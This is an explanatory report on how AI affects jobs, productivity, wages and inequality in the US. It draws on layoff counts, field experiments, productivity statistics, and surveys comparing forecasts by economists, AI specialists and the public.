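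Slower growth of the workforce can't fully explain the shortfall in office jobs, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged. This matches the findings on young workers, but it doesn't show how many of the 1.5 million jobs are missing because of AI.

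### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They attributed 28% of these cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*).

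The exact number for AI was 20,992, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026), in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*. That was more than 16 times October's figure, which must have been about 1,300, or 3% of that month's cuts. The jump probably has a lot to do with one company, Procter & Gamble, and can't reflect a sudden change in what AI can do. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, more than any other state.

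From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, up 160% from the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose faster, from about 5% to 21%, because total cuts fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%. Much of the 2025 total came from government cuts, which have since dropped by 92%.

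Employers outside the technology industry now account for more of these announcements, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most on record for their industry, and Allstate is among those planning to reduce staff through AI projects. Technology companies have still announced the most cuts of any industry in 2026, with 178,450.

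All these numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. About 1% of employees are laid off or discharged each month. With roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls, that is about 1.6 million people. The cuts attributed to AI in November equaled about 1.3% of that number, and the monthly average for 2026, about 12,900, equaled about 0.8%.

The comparison is only approximate. Challenger counts announced cuts, some of which take years to carry out and may involve leaving posts empty, while official statistics count people who have left. Most layoffs are also never publicly announced. The cuts in Challenger's November count, for all reasons combined, equal less than 5% of a normal month's layoffs. AI could have contributed to some of the layoffs outside that count, so the true figure could be higher than 1.3%. Challenger's 28% cannot be applied to all layoffs, because large companies with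 a plan to explain to investors are not typical employers.

SIEPR cites two prominent people in the AI industry who think companies are using AI as an excuse for layoffs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for overstaffed companies. Both men make money from AI, so they have reason to play down its harm. But an executive who over-hired in 2021 also has reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because becoming more efficient is a more flattering explanation than having made a mistake.

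A company that blames AI for layoffs may also be telling the truth even when software has not replaced anyone. SIEPR suggests that some firms are cutting staff to free up cash for investment in AI. Those workers have lost their jobs because of AI, but the work they did may still need doing. One way to distinguish these cases from replacement is to ask which tasks the software has taken over. If an announcement names the tasks, outsiders can try to check the claim. Challenger and the data company Lightcast advise employers to specify the tasks in their plans, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

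SIEPR reports that personnel managers told researchers they see AI's effects more in merged roles and in jobs that firms choose not to fill. Challenger also tracks hiring plans, which were 36% higher in 2026 than a year earlier. But hiring fewer trainees does not count as a job cut, so the layoff count would leave out most of the losses that the payroll studies find among young workers.

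## Evidence on productivity, wages and inequality

AI helps people do many tasks faster, and US output per hour has grown about twice as fast since late 2022 as it did in the 2010s. Economists can't yet tell how much of that speedup comes from AI. Earlier automation probably widened wage gaps. Generative AI mostly narrows differences in performance between people who do the same job, and it has had little measurable effect on pay so far. Workers receive a smaller share of US income than they did in 2000, but most of that fall came before ChatGPT.

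### Experiments in customer support, writing and coding

Some of the best evidence that generative AI raises output comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which allowed the researchers to compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. According to SIEPR, the assistant increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% overall, and by about 30% for novices and less skilled agents. The most skilled agents did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

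A likely reason is that the assistant suggested that beginners do what the best agents already did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), based on a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, reports that AI can also disrupt the work of top performers.

Experiments on writing have found similar effects. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas describes one in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks from their own line of work, such as press releases. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, and finished 0.8 standard deviations faster (a standard deviation is a typical difference between one person and another). Graders who did not know which writers had used ChatGPT rated that group's texts 0.4 standard deviations higher. The weaker writers gained the most from having access to ChatGPT.

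In coding, the gains shrink as the setting becomes more realistic. Sida Peng and three co-authors asked developers to build a simple web server, and those with the coding assistant Copilot finished 56% faster. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and five co-authors then ran trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Developers with AI completed 26% more code changes, but a smaller share of their software builds succeeded.

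An earlier experiment by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI slowed developers down. In 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well and took about 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

That slowdown is now a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but judged its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to join a study in which they might have to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones who gained most from AI, so the results likely understate the speed-up. The mistake developers made about their own speed in the earlier study still matters, because many estimates of AI's benefits rely on workers' reports of the time they save.

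A Swedish trial of breast screening is one of the few to measure both speed and quality, though it used image-reading software rather than generative AI. Jessie Gommers and her co-authors randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers.

### Who does worse with AI

In an experiment with 640 Kenyan small-business owners, Nicholas Otis and four co-authors gave some owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp for five months and gave the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, but struggling businesses did 8% to 10% worse. SIEPR reports that less skilled owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit them.

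The difference seems to be how much judgement the user needs. A support agent receives a suggestion for the problem she is handling and soon learns whether it worked, while a shopkeeper has to decide what to ask and which advice to ignore. People who run a shop badly may also make these decisions badly.

Even highly trained people can trust AI too much. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors tested how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with and without GPT-4. On tasks the model could do well, consultants who used it worked 25% faster, and graders rated their results 40% better. On a task beyond its abilities, they performed 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it. Current models can do far more, so consultants would meet such tasks less often, but they would still have to recognise those tasks.

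Using AI may also slow learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished only about two minutes faster and scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The sample is small, but if the effect holds more widely, an employer that measured only how fast tasks were finished would miss it.

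### Why faster tasks may not raise national output

AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job. If a programmer spends 30% of her week writing code and AI halves that time, she saves 15% of the week. If she fills the saved time with equally valuable work, her output rises by about 18% (1 ÷ 0.85), although she now codes twice as fast. The company may still gain nothing if her code then waits a week for a colleague to review it.

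Many people also use AI rarely or not at all. According to SIEPR, about 20% of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey used it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in 2024 that users saved 5% to 6% of their working hours, or about 1.4% of hours across all workers. Their estimate relies on workers' own reports, and some of the saved time may have gone into longer breaks.

Ivan Yotzov and his co-authors surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 80% reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Firms may also be spending money on AI before they benefit from it, because they first have to retrain staff and reorganise work. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because productivity dips before it rises. It fits the history of computers, but it is hard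 to disprove in the short run, because early productivity figures would be disappointing whether the technology raised productivity later or never did.

Official statistics can miss gains too. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) explain in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If an accountant uses AI to do the same tax returns for half the price, her output can appear to fall. Other measures can overstate gains. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality declined, so counting titles would exaggerate what readers gained.

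### US productivity in 2026

US output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, which is a rise of about 0.9% within the quarter. Growth in the previous three quarters therefore averaged only about 1.6% at an annual rate.

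Productivity growth of 2.1% is respectable, but slower than in 2025. Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson put 2025 growth at about 2.7% and argued that an AI take-off was visible in the data. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had been sceptical, then agreed that AI might be contributing. Productivity growth has since slowed, even though AI systems have improved a great deal. The slowdown doesn't refute either economist, because single years are noisy and the bureau revises its figures.

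Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, looked for AI's influence industry by industry. Productivity grew by about 2.5% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s, and a few industries accounted for most of the improvement. Industries where more firms used AI tended to have faster productivity growth, by about two percentage points for each ten-point difference in adoption. But adoption explained only about 3% of the variation across industries in how much their contributions to national productivity growth had changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information industry, which uses AI more.

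Industries that use AI heavily may have been growing faster all along. Soto and his colleagues at the Federal Reserve grouped industries by exposure to AI and found higher productivity growth in the exposed ones, but the trends in all groups had been fairly steady over time. If AI were already transforming the exposed industries, the gap in growth should have widened.

Some economists interpret the evidence from the same industries differently. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that AI was making a large contribution because output in information and communication technology had risen in late 2025 while employment fell. However, output per worker also rises when a company lays off the excess workers it hired in 2021.

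Estimates of AI's contribution to productivity vary widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put it at 0.01 percentage points in 2025, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used workers' reports of time saved to estimate a total gain of up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. In a study of over 12,000 European firms, Iñaki Aldasoro and his co-authors estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, with no loss of employment in the short run.

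Many Americans expect AI to help economic growth. The evidence for this is good in individual workplaces but only suggestive in the national accounts.

### How large the gain could become

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity very little, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it doesn't rise merely because firms buy more machines.

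Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the saving to the whole economy roughly equals the share of the economy that becomes cheaper times how much cheaper it becomes. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of all costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the economy saves 0.3%. For AI as a whole, this gives:

productivity gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour share

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a figure ten times as high. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs:

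| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are each at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply. The least certain input is the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu took his figure of 23% from research on computer vision, which tells us little about chatbots or about the AI agents that now carry out long tasks on their own.

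Acemoglu's estimate is best read as one made in 2024, although he has not abandoned it. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gave his figure as roughly 0.55%, which comes from a version of the estimate that allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in October 2026 that agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that businesses were slow to use them in production.

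Allowing for better models raises the estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects that AI will raise output on affected tasks by an average of 175% over the decade. Multiplying this by a 19.9% share of tasks and a 57% labour share gives a total gain of about 20%. But a worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the cost of a task by 64%, not 175%. Put into the formula as a cost saving, the same projection gives about 7%, close to Aghion and Bunel's figure. (The formula suits small changes, so it is only a rough guide here.)

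*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents scenarios ranging from a gain of 0.7% to 13.4% over six years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much work AI will do and how soon, which past productivity figures can't resolve.

### How earlier automation affected wages

Computers changed the mix of jobs before generative AI did. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2003) argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down. Routine work such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly often paid middling wages. Well-paid work such as managing a team and badly paid work such as cleaning hotel rooms are both hard to reduce to rules.

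If machines take over middle-paid jobs, employment should grow at both ends of the pay scale, a pattern economists call job polarisation. In *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found this pattern in 16 western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell by about nine percentage points, while the shares of the best-paid and worst-paid occupations grew.

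Polarisation of occupations may not mean polarisation of pay, because people in the same occupation earn very different amounts. Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn sorted American workers by their own hourly wage instead of their occupation's average. They found that the middle-wage group had shrunk since 1973 and the high-wage group had grown, but the low-wage group had also shrunk slightly.

The best-known estimate of how much automation widened wage gaps comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided US workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, ethnicity and country of birth. They estimated how much automation had reduced the labour share in each industry since the 1980s, then assigned these losses to the groups that had done the routine work in those industries in 1980. Men without a high-school diploma who had worked on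 assembly lines scored high on this measure of task displacement, and women with postgraduate degrees scored low.

Groups with more task displacement saw their wages fall relative to other groups, even when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for weaker unions, imports and firms' market power. They concluded that task displacement accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016. They also estimated that automation cut the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8%.

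The 50% to 70% range concerns differences in average wages between groups, so it does not cover wage gaps between people of the same age, sex and education, or the rise of the top 1%. The estimate also relies partly on treating a fall in an industry's labour share as a sign of automation, although such a fall could have other causes.

Other economists give more weight to policy. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank close to the unions, blame high unemployment, weaker unions and trade agreements that exposed factory workers to foreign competition. David Card and John DiNardo objected in 2002 that wage inequality had risen sharply in the early 1980s and then levelled off in the 1990s, when computers were spreading fastest. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that a shortage of workers after the pandemic led to rapid pay rises at the bottom,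 which reversed about a third of the increase in the gap between high and low earners since 1980.

Automation was probably one of the main causes of wider wage gaps, though how much it contributed is uncertain. History therefore gives some support to the 54% of Americans who see a high risk that AI will increase inequality. However, earlier machines mostly displaced factory workers and clerks, while generative AI can do much of the work of graduates.

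### Narrower gaps within jobs, wider gaps between them

Most experiments suggest that generative AI helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones. Guillermo Cruces and his co-authors gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve. The better educated scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated without AI, but only 0.14 higher with it. Most of the original gap returned when everyone then worked without AI, so using it had improved people's work without teaching them the skill.

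Researchers decide who gets AI in these experiments, but elsewhere people and firms choose whether to use it. Imas notes that white-collar workers on middle to high wages use AI most, and that a Boston Consulting Group survey found managers using it nearly twice as much as front-line staff. Workers in jobs where AI is of little use, such as cleaning, do not benefit even if it would have helped them in another occupation, such as law.

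The gap between age groups may also widen. The lower-performing workers in the experiments were often beginners, and employers in exposed occupations have been hiring fewer beginners. A beginner who becomes 30% more productive with AI benefits only if she is hired. Experience could become more valuable if firms want people who can check AI's work, or less valuable if beginners using AI can match experienced workers.

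AI adoption is uneven across firms and countries. In Aldasoro's European data, 45% of large firms had adopted AI, compared with 24% of small ones, and firms that spent more on training gained more from AI. Adoption was also higher in countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands (36%) than in Romania and Bulgaria (28%). Differences are larger worldwide. Anthropic's 2025 usage data showed far less use of Claude per person in India and Nigeria than in Singapore.

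Pay can become more equal within every job and less equal overall. Economists split the variance of pay, a measure of how spread out it is, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within jobs + variance between jobs' average pay

Suppose two support agents earn $18 and $22 an hour and two lawyers earn $60 and $80. AI then halves the pay gap within each job and raises the lawyers' average pay but not the agents', so the agents earn $19 and $21 and the lawyers $80 and $90. The variance in pay within jobs falls from 52 to 13, but the variance between jobs rises from 625 to 1,056. An experiment with only support agents would show the narrower gap within their job but not the wider gap between jobs.

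Higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay either. Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect on wages depends on which tasks a machine takes over. When it does the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more skill and pays better, but fewer people can do it. When it does the difficult parts, more people can compete for the job, so it pays less. Generative AI could take over either kind of task, even within one occupation.

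So far, the best direct evidence shows hardly any effect on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study ruled out changes in earnings of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Many of the 25,000 workers reported saving time, so the benefit must have gone to their employers, their customers or the workers themselves (through an easier day). Earnings did grow faster for the few who changed occupation.

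### Do owners gain most?

Recent US figures are consistent with the belief that owners are gaining more than workers. According to Newsroom America, unit labour costs (what firms pay workers per unit of output) fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026. Prices were rising, so the labour share, which equals unit labour costs divided by the price of output, must have fallen.

A single quarter's data proves little, but pay has been weak for longer than that. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reports that wages were not keeping up with inflation despite strong productivity growth. Nicole Cervi, an economist at the bank Wells Fargo, said that workers didn't seem to be benefiting. She suggested a reason unrelated to AI, which is that few people are changing jobs, often the way they get a pay rise.

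The labour share was falling long before generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for US businesses outside farming dropped from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the labour share in companies worldwide had fallen by about five percentage points since 1975. They attributed roughly half of the decline to cheaper computers and machines, which encouraged firms to use more equipment and less labour.

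Other economists have proposed different causes. Autor and four co-authors blamed the growth of "superstar" firms, which make large profits with relatively few workers. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated that about a third of the US decline up to 2013 came from how statisticians divide the income of self-employed people into pay and profit. They thought that moving work abroad had probably caused much of the rest. These explanations overlap, because a superstar firm may owe its position to software or to cheap foreign suppliers.

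Market concentration could let AI companies keep more of the gains from AI. Soto and colleagues report that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM, a type of memory chip that AI systems need. Tania Babina and three co-authors found that US firms that invested in AI grew faster, that larger firms benefited most, and that industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. Their data end in 2018, before generative AI. Having only a few large suppliers doesn't guarantee that all of them will make high profits, because competition between AI developers can pass much of the benefit to customers.

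Share ownership is very unequal, which is the strongest evidence that a boom in company profits would favour the rich. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the wealthiest 10% of US households hold nearly 90% of shares and mutual funds, and the wealthiest 1% hold about half. These figures exclude shares owned by traditional pension funds. About 58% of families owned some shares in 2022, often through a retirement account, but most owned little.

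The wealthiest tenth of households own about two-thirds of all household wealth and an even larger portion of shares, so a rise in share prices alone increases wealth inequality. Andrea Eisfeldt and three co-authors found that shares of companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI outperformed those of less exposed companies by 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. This difference reflects what investors expected, not profits that firms had already made.

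The 65% of Britons who expect AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies are therefore right about who is positioned to gain, but nobody has yet measured how much of the recent shift in income is due to AI.

The largest figures for owners' gains come from models. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that income moves from workers to investors in every scenario that Korinek and colleagues considered. In the most extreme one, the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and GDP is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. For every $100 of income without AI, workers would have received $60 and owners $40. With AI, that $100 becomes $132, of which workers receive about $59 and owners about $73. Workers as a group therefore earn about the same as they would have without AI, while owners earn about 80% more.

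This result follows from the assumption that AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and mostly replaces people. If AI made workers more productive without replacing them, or if governments taxed and redistributed the extra income, much less of the gain would stay with owners.

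## Forecasts by economists, AI specialists and the public

Past employment data cannot prove or disprove what people expect AI to do by 2046, but researchers can compare the public's expectations with those of people who know more about AI or the economy. In the most detailed comparison so far, economists and the public gave similar estimates for growth, work and wealth but disagreed about what the government should do.

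### Four groups and three scenarios

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people who have predicted events unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments. All the forecasts are about the United States.

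The survey took eight hours on average, so people had far more time to think than in a poll. But only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers partly corrected for this by weighting the answers. Members of the public came from an online recruitment platform, and people willing to spend hours on economic forecasts may not be typical.

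Respondents gave both unconditional and conditional forecasts. An unconditional forecast is what someone expects after taking everything into account, including doubts about how fast AI will improve. A conditional forecast is what they would expect if AI reached a particular level by 2030. The survey described three levels:

- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
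- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median forecasts for annual growth up to 2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% respectively. Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives:

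0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

This matches their median unconditional forecast, although combining conditional medians doesn't always give the unconditional median. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth may therefore expect much faster growth if AI advances rapidly, but think such progress unlikely.

The table gives each group's median forecasts. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

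| Median forecast | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
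| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

### How much of the change is due to AI

Most of the fall in labour force participation that economists expect has little to do with AI. Even with slow AI progress, they expect participation to drop to 59.2% by 2050, largely because the population is ageing. Their forecast that assumes no particular pace of AI progress is only 0.9 percentage points lower, or about 2.4 million of today's 270 million adults. If AI advances rapidly, they expect participation to be 4.2 points lower than with slow progress, or about 11 million people. Karger and colleagues round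 this to 10 million lost jobs.

Those 10 million people have left the labour force. Economists expect an unemployment rate of 5% in 2050, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. AI specialists expect 8% in the rapid scenario. If these forecasts are right, much of the harm would not show up in the unemployment rate, which counts only people looking for work as unemployed.

Economists also expect inequality to rise. Under rapid AI progress, they forecast that the richest tenth of US households will hold 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71.2% in 2023 on a measure that gives a somewhat higher share than the Federal Reserve's. The share last reached 80% in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. In the same scenario, economists expect the labour share to fall from about 55% to 45%.

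But they don't expect the typical household to become poorer. Their median forecast for household income, adjusted for inflation, rises from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050, or to $100,000 if AI progress is rapid. These forecasts support the common belief that owners will gain most from AI, but not the stronger belief that most other people will lose.

Economists expected AI to have modest effects on growth mainly because businesses take a long time to adopt new technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned population ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

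In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80% chance that labour force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5% and 61%. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

Economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Karger and colleagues attributed about 60% of the variance in forecasts of participation in 2050 to individual economists' own uncertainty and 40% to disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario. Disagreement about which scenario was likely contributed only 0.2%. Some of the 40% may still reflect disagreement about AI itself rather than its economic effects, because two economists could read the same description and imagine quite different machines.

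### Similar forecasts, different policies

Economists and the public differed most over a job guarantee, under which the government would offer any adult a job with benefits paying at least $15 an hour. Among the public, 57% supported it, compared with 14% of economists. The gap was smaller for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which 48% of the public and 37% of economists supported. Retraining for displaced workers had majority support in both groups, at 79% of the public and 72% of economists.

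Different expectations about job losses can't explain the gap in support for the job guarantee, since the public was slightly more optimistic about participation than economists were. Economists predicted the guarantee would raise participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, yet 57% of them opposed it, so they must object to something else, such as its cost or the kind of jobs it would create. People can also want a guarantee without expecting many to need it, just as they insure their homes without expecting a fire.

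### Why Pew found a wider gap

Pew's 2024 surveys had found a much larger difference between experts and the public. In them, 64% of US adults but only 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of the experts, 19% expected more jobs and 33% expected little change (Stanford HAI, *Public Opinion*, 2026). While 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, only 23% of the public did.

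Part of the explanation is that the two studies chose different experts. Pew surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences, who know a lot about the technology but not necessarily about labour markets. They were also more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally (76% compared with 24%). McClain and colleagues caution that the results represent only the experts who responded. Those experts' opinions also varied widely. For example, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country.

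The experts were not more hopeful about every occupation. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

Pew also asked for a direction rather than a number, which can make a small difference in expectations look large. Suppose that experts on average forecast no change in employment and the public forecasts a 2% fall. If individual forecasts in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four percentage points, 50% of experts and 69% of the public expect a fall. A poll would show a 19-point gap, although the average forecasts differ by only two points.

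This can't be the whole explanation, because the public in the later survey was no gloomier than the economists. Assuming rapid AI progress lowered the public's median forecast for participation in 2050 by 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 for economists and 6 for AI specialists. One possible reason is that respondents, unlike Pew's, saw a graph of past participation, which has never changed very quickly, and may have kept their forecasts close to it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the graph could have made all the forecasts too cautious.

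Medians also don't show how many people hold extreme views. If 40% of the public expected participation to collapse and everyone else expected little change, the median forecast would still be little change.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 Americans what AI can do, how widely people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs, among other questions. It entered their answers into an economic model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that typical answers implied an unemployment rate of about 5% in 2030, one percentage point above the rate in November 2026. About 10% of people gave answers in line with the company's extreme scenario, in which unemployment reaches nearly 12%, according to Axios.

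The model calculated these unemployment rates from respondents' answers to other questions. It could calculate 5% even for someone who expects mass unemployment, because it assumes that many displaced workers move into other occupations. Still, both surveys suggest that many people who expect "fewer jobs" also hold views about AI and the economy that imply fairly small job losses.

### Warnings from AI companies

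The best-known prediction of mass job losses comes from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, even the AI specialists, about half of whom worked in the industry, gave a lower median forecast for 2050 in a scenario of rapid AI progress.

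Amodei has since changed his emphasis several times (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people could do much more of the remaining 10%. A month later he wrote that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

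In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that no occupation in the US government's database has all its tasks done by Claude, and that complex work still needs people to direct the software and catch its mistakes.

So far, the evidence is closer to McCrory's view. The earliest date in Amodei's range, May 2026, passed without a jump in unemployment. A rate of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed Americans, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. Even the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is far smaller than the 50% loss Amodei described. But his range runs until 2030, and he said only that AI "could" have these effects, so the prediction has not yet failed.

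Both men have an interest in what people believe about AI. A warning that AI can replace half of all junior office staff also implies that Anthropic's product is very powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". But a company about to sell shares to the public may prefer to sound reassuring. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) cites a *Business Insider* report that AI executives began to talk more about sharing the benefits because their companies were preparing to list on the stock market.

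Amodei's warning in June went against that interest, which makes it more likely that he believes it. He also proposed measures that could cost his company money, such as taxing AI firms to fund a basic income if demand for human work falls permanently. But his sincerity is not evidence that he is right, and running an AI company gives him better information about what AI can do than about how employers will respond.

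### AI progress since the survey closed

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Still, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was imminent.

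AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly what the slow scenario described for 2030. Slow progress in software therefore looks less likely than the 39% chance economists gave the slow scenario as a whole. But the moderate and rapid scenarios also require capable robots, and success in programming is weak evidence about robotics.

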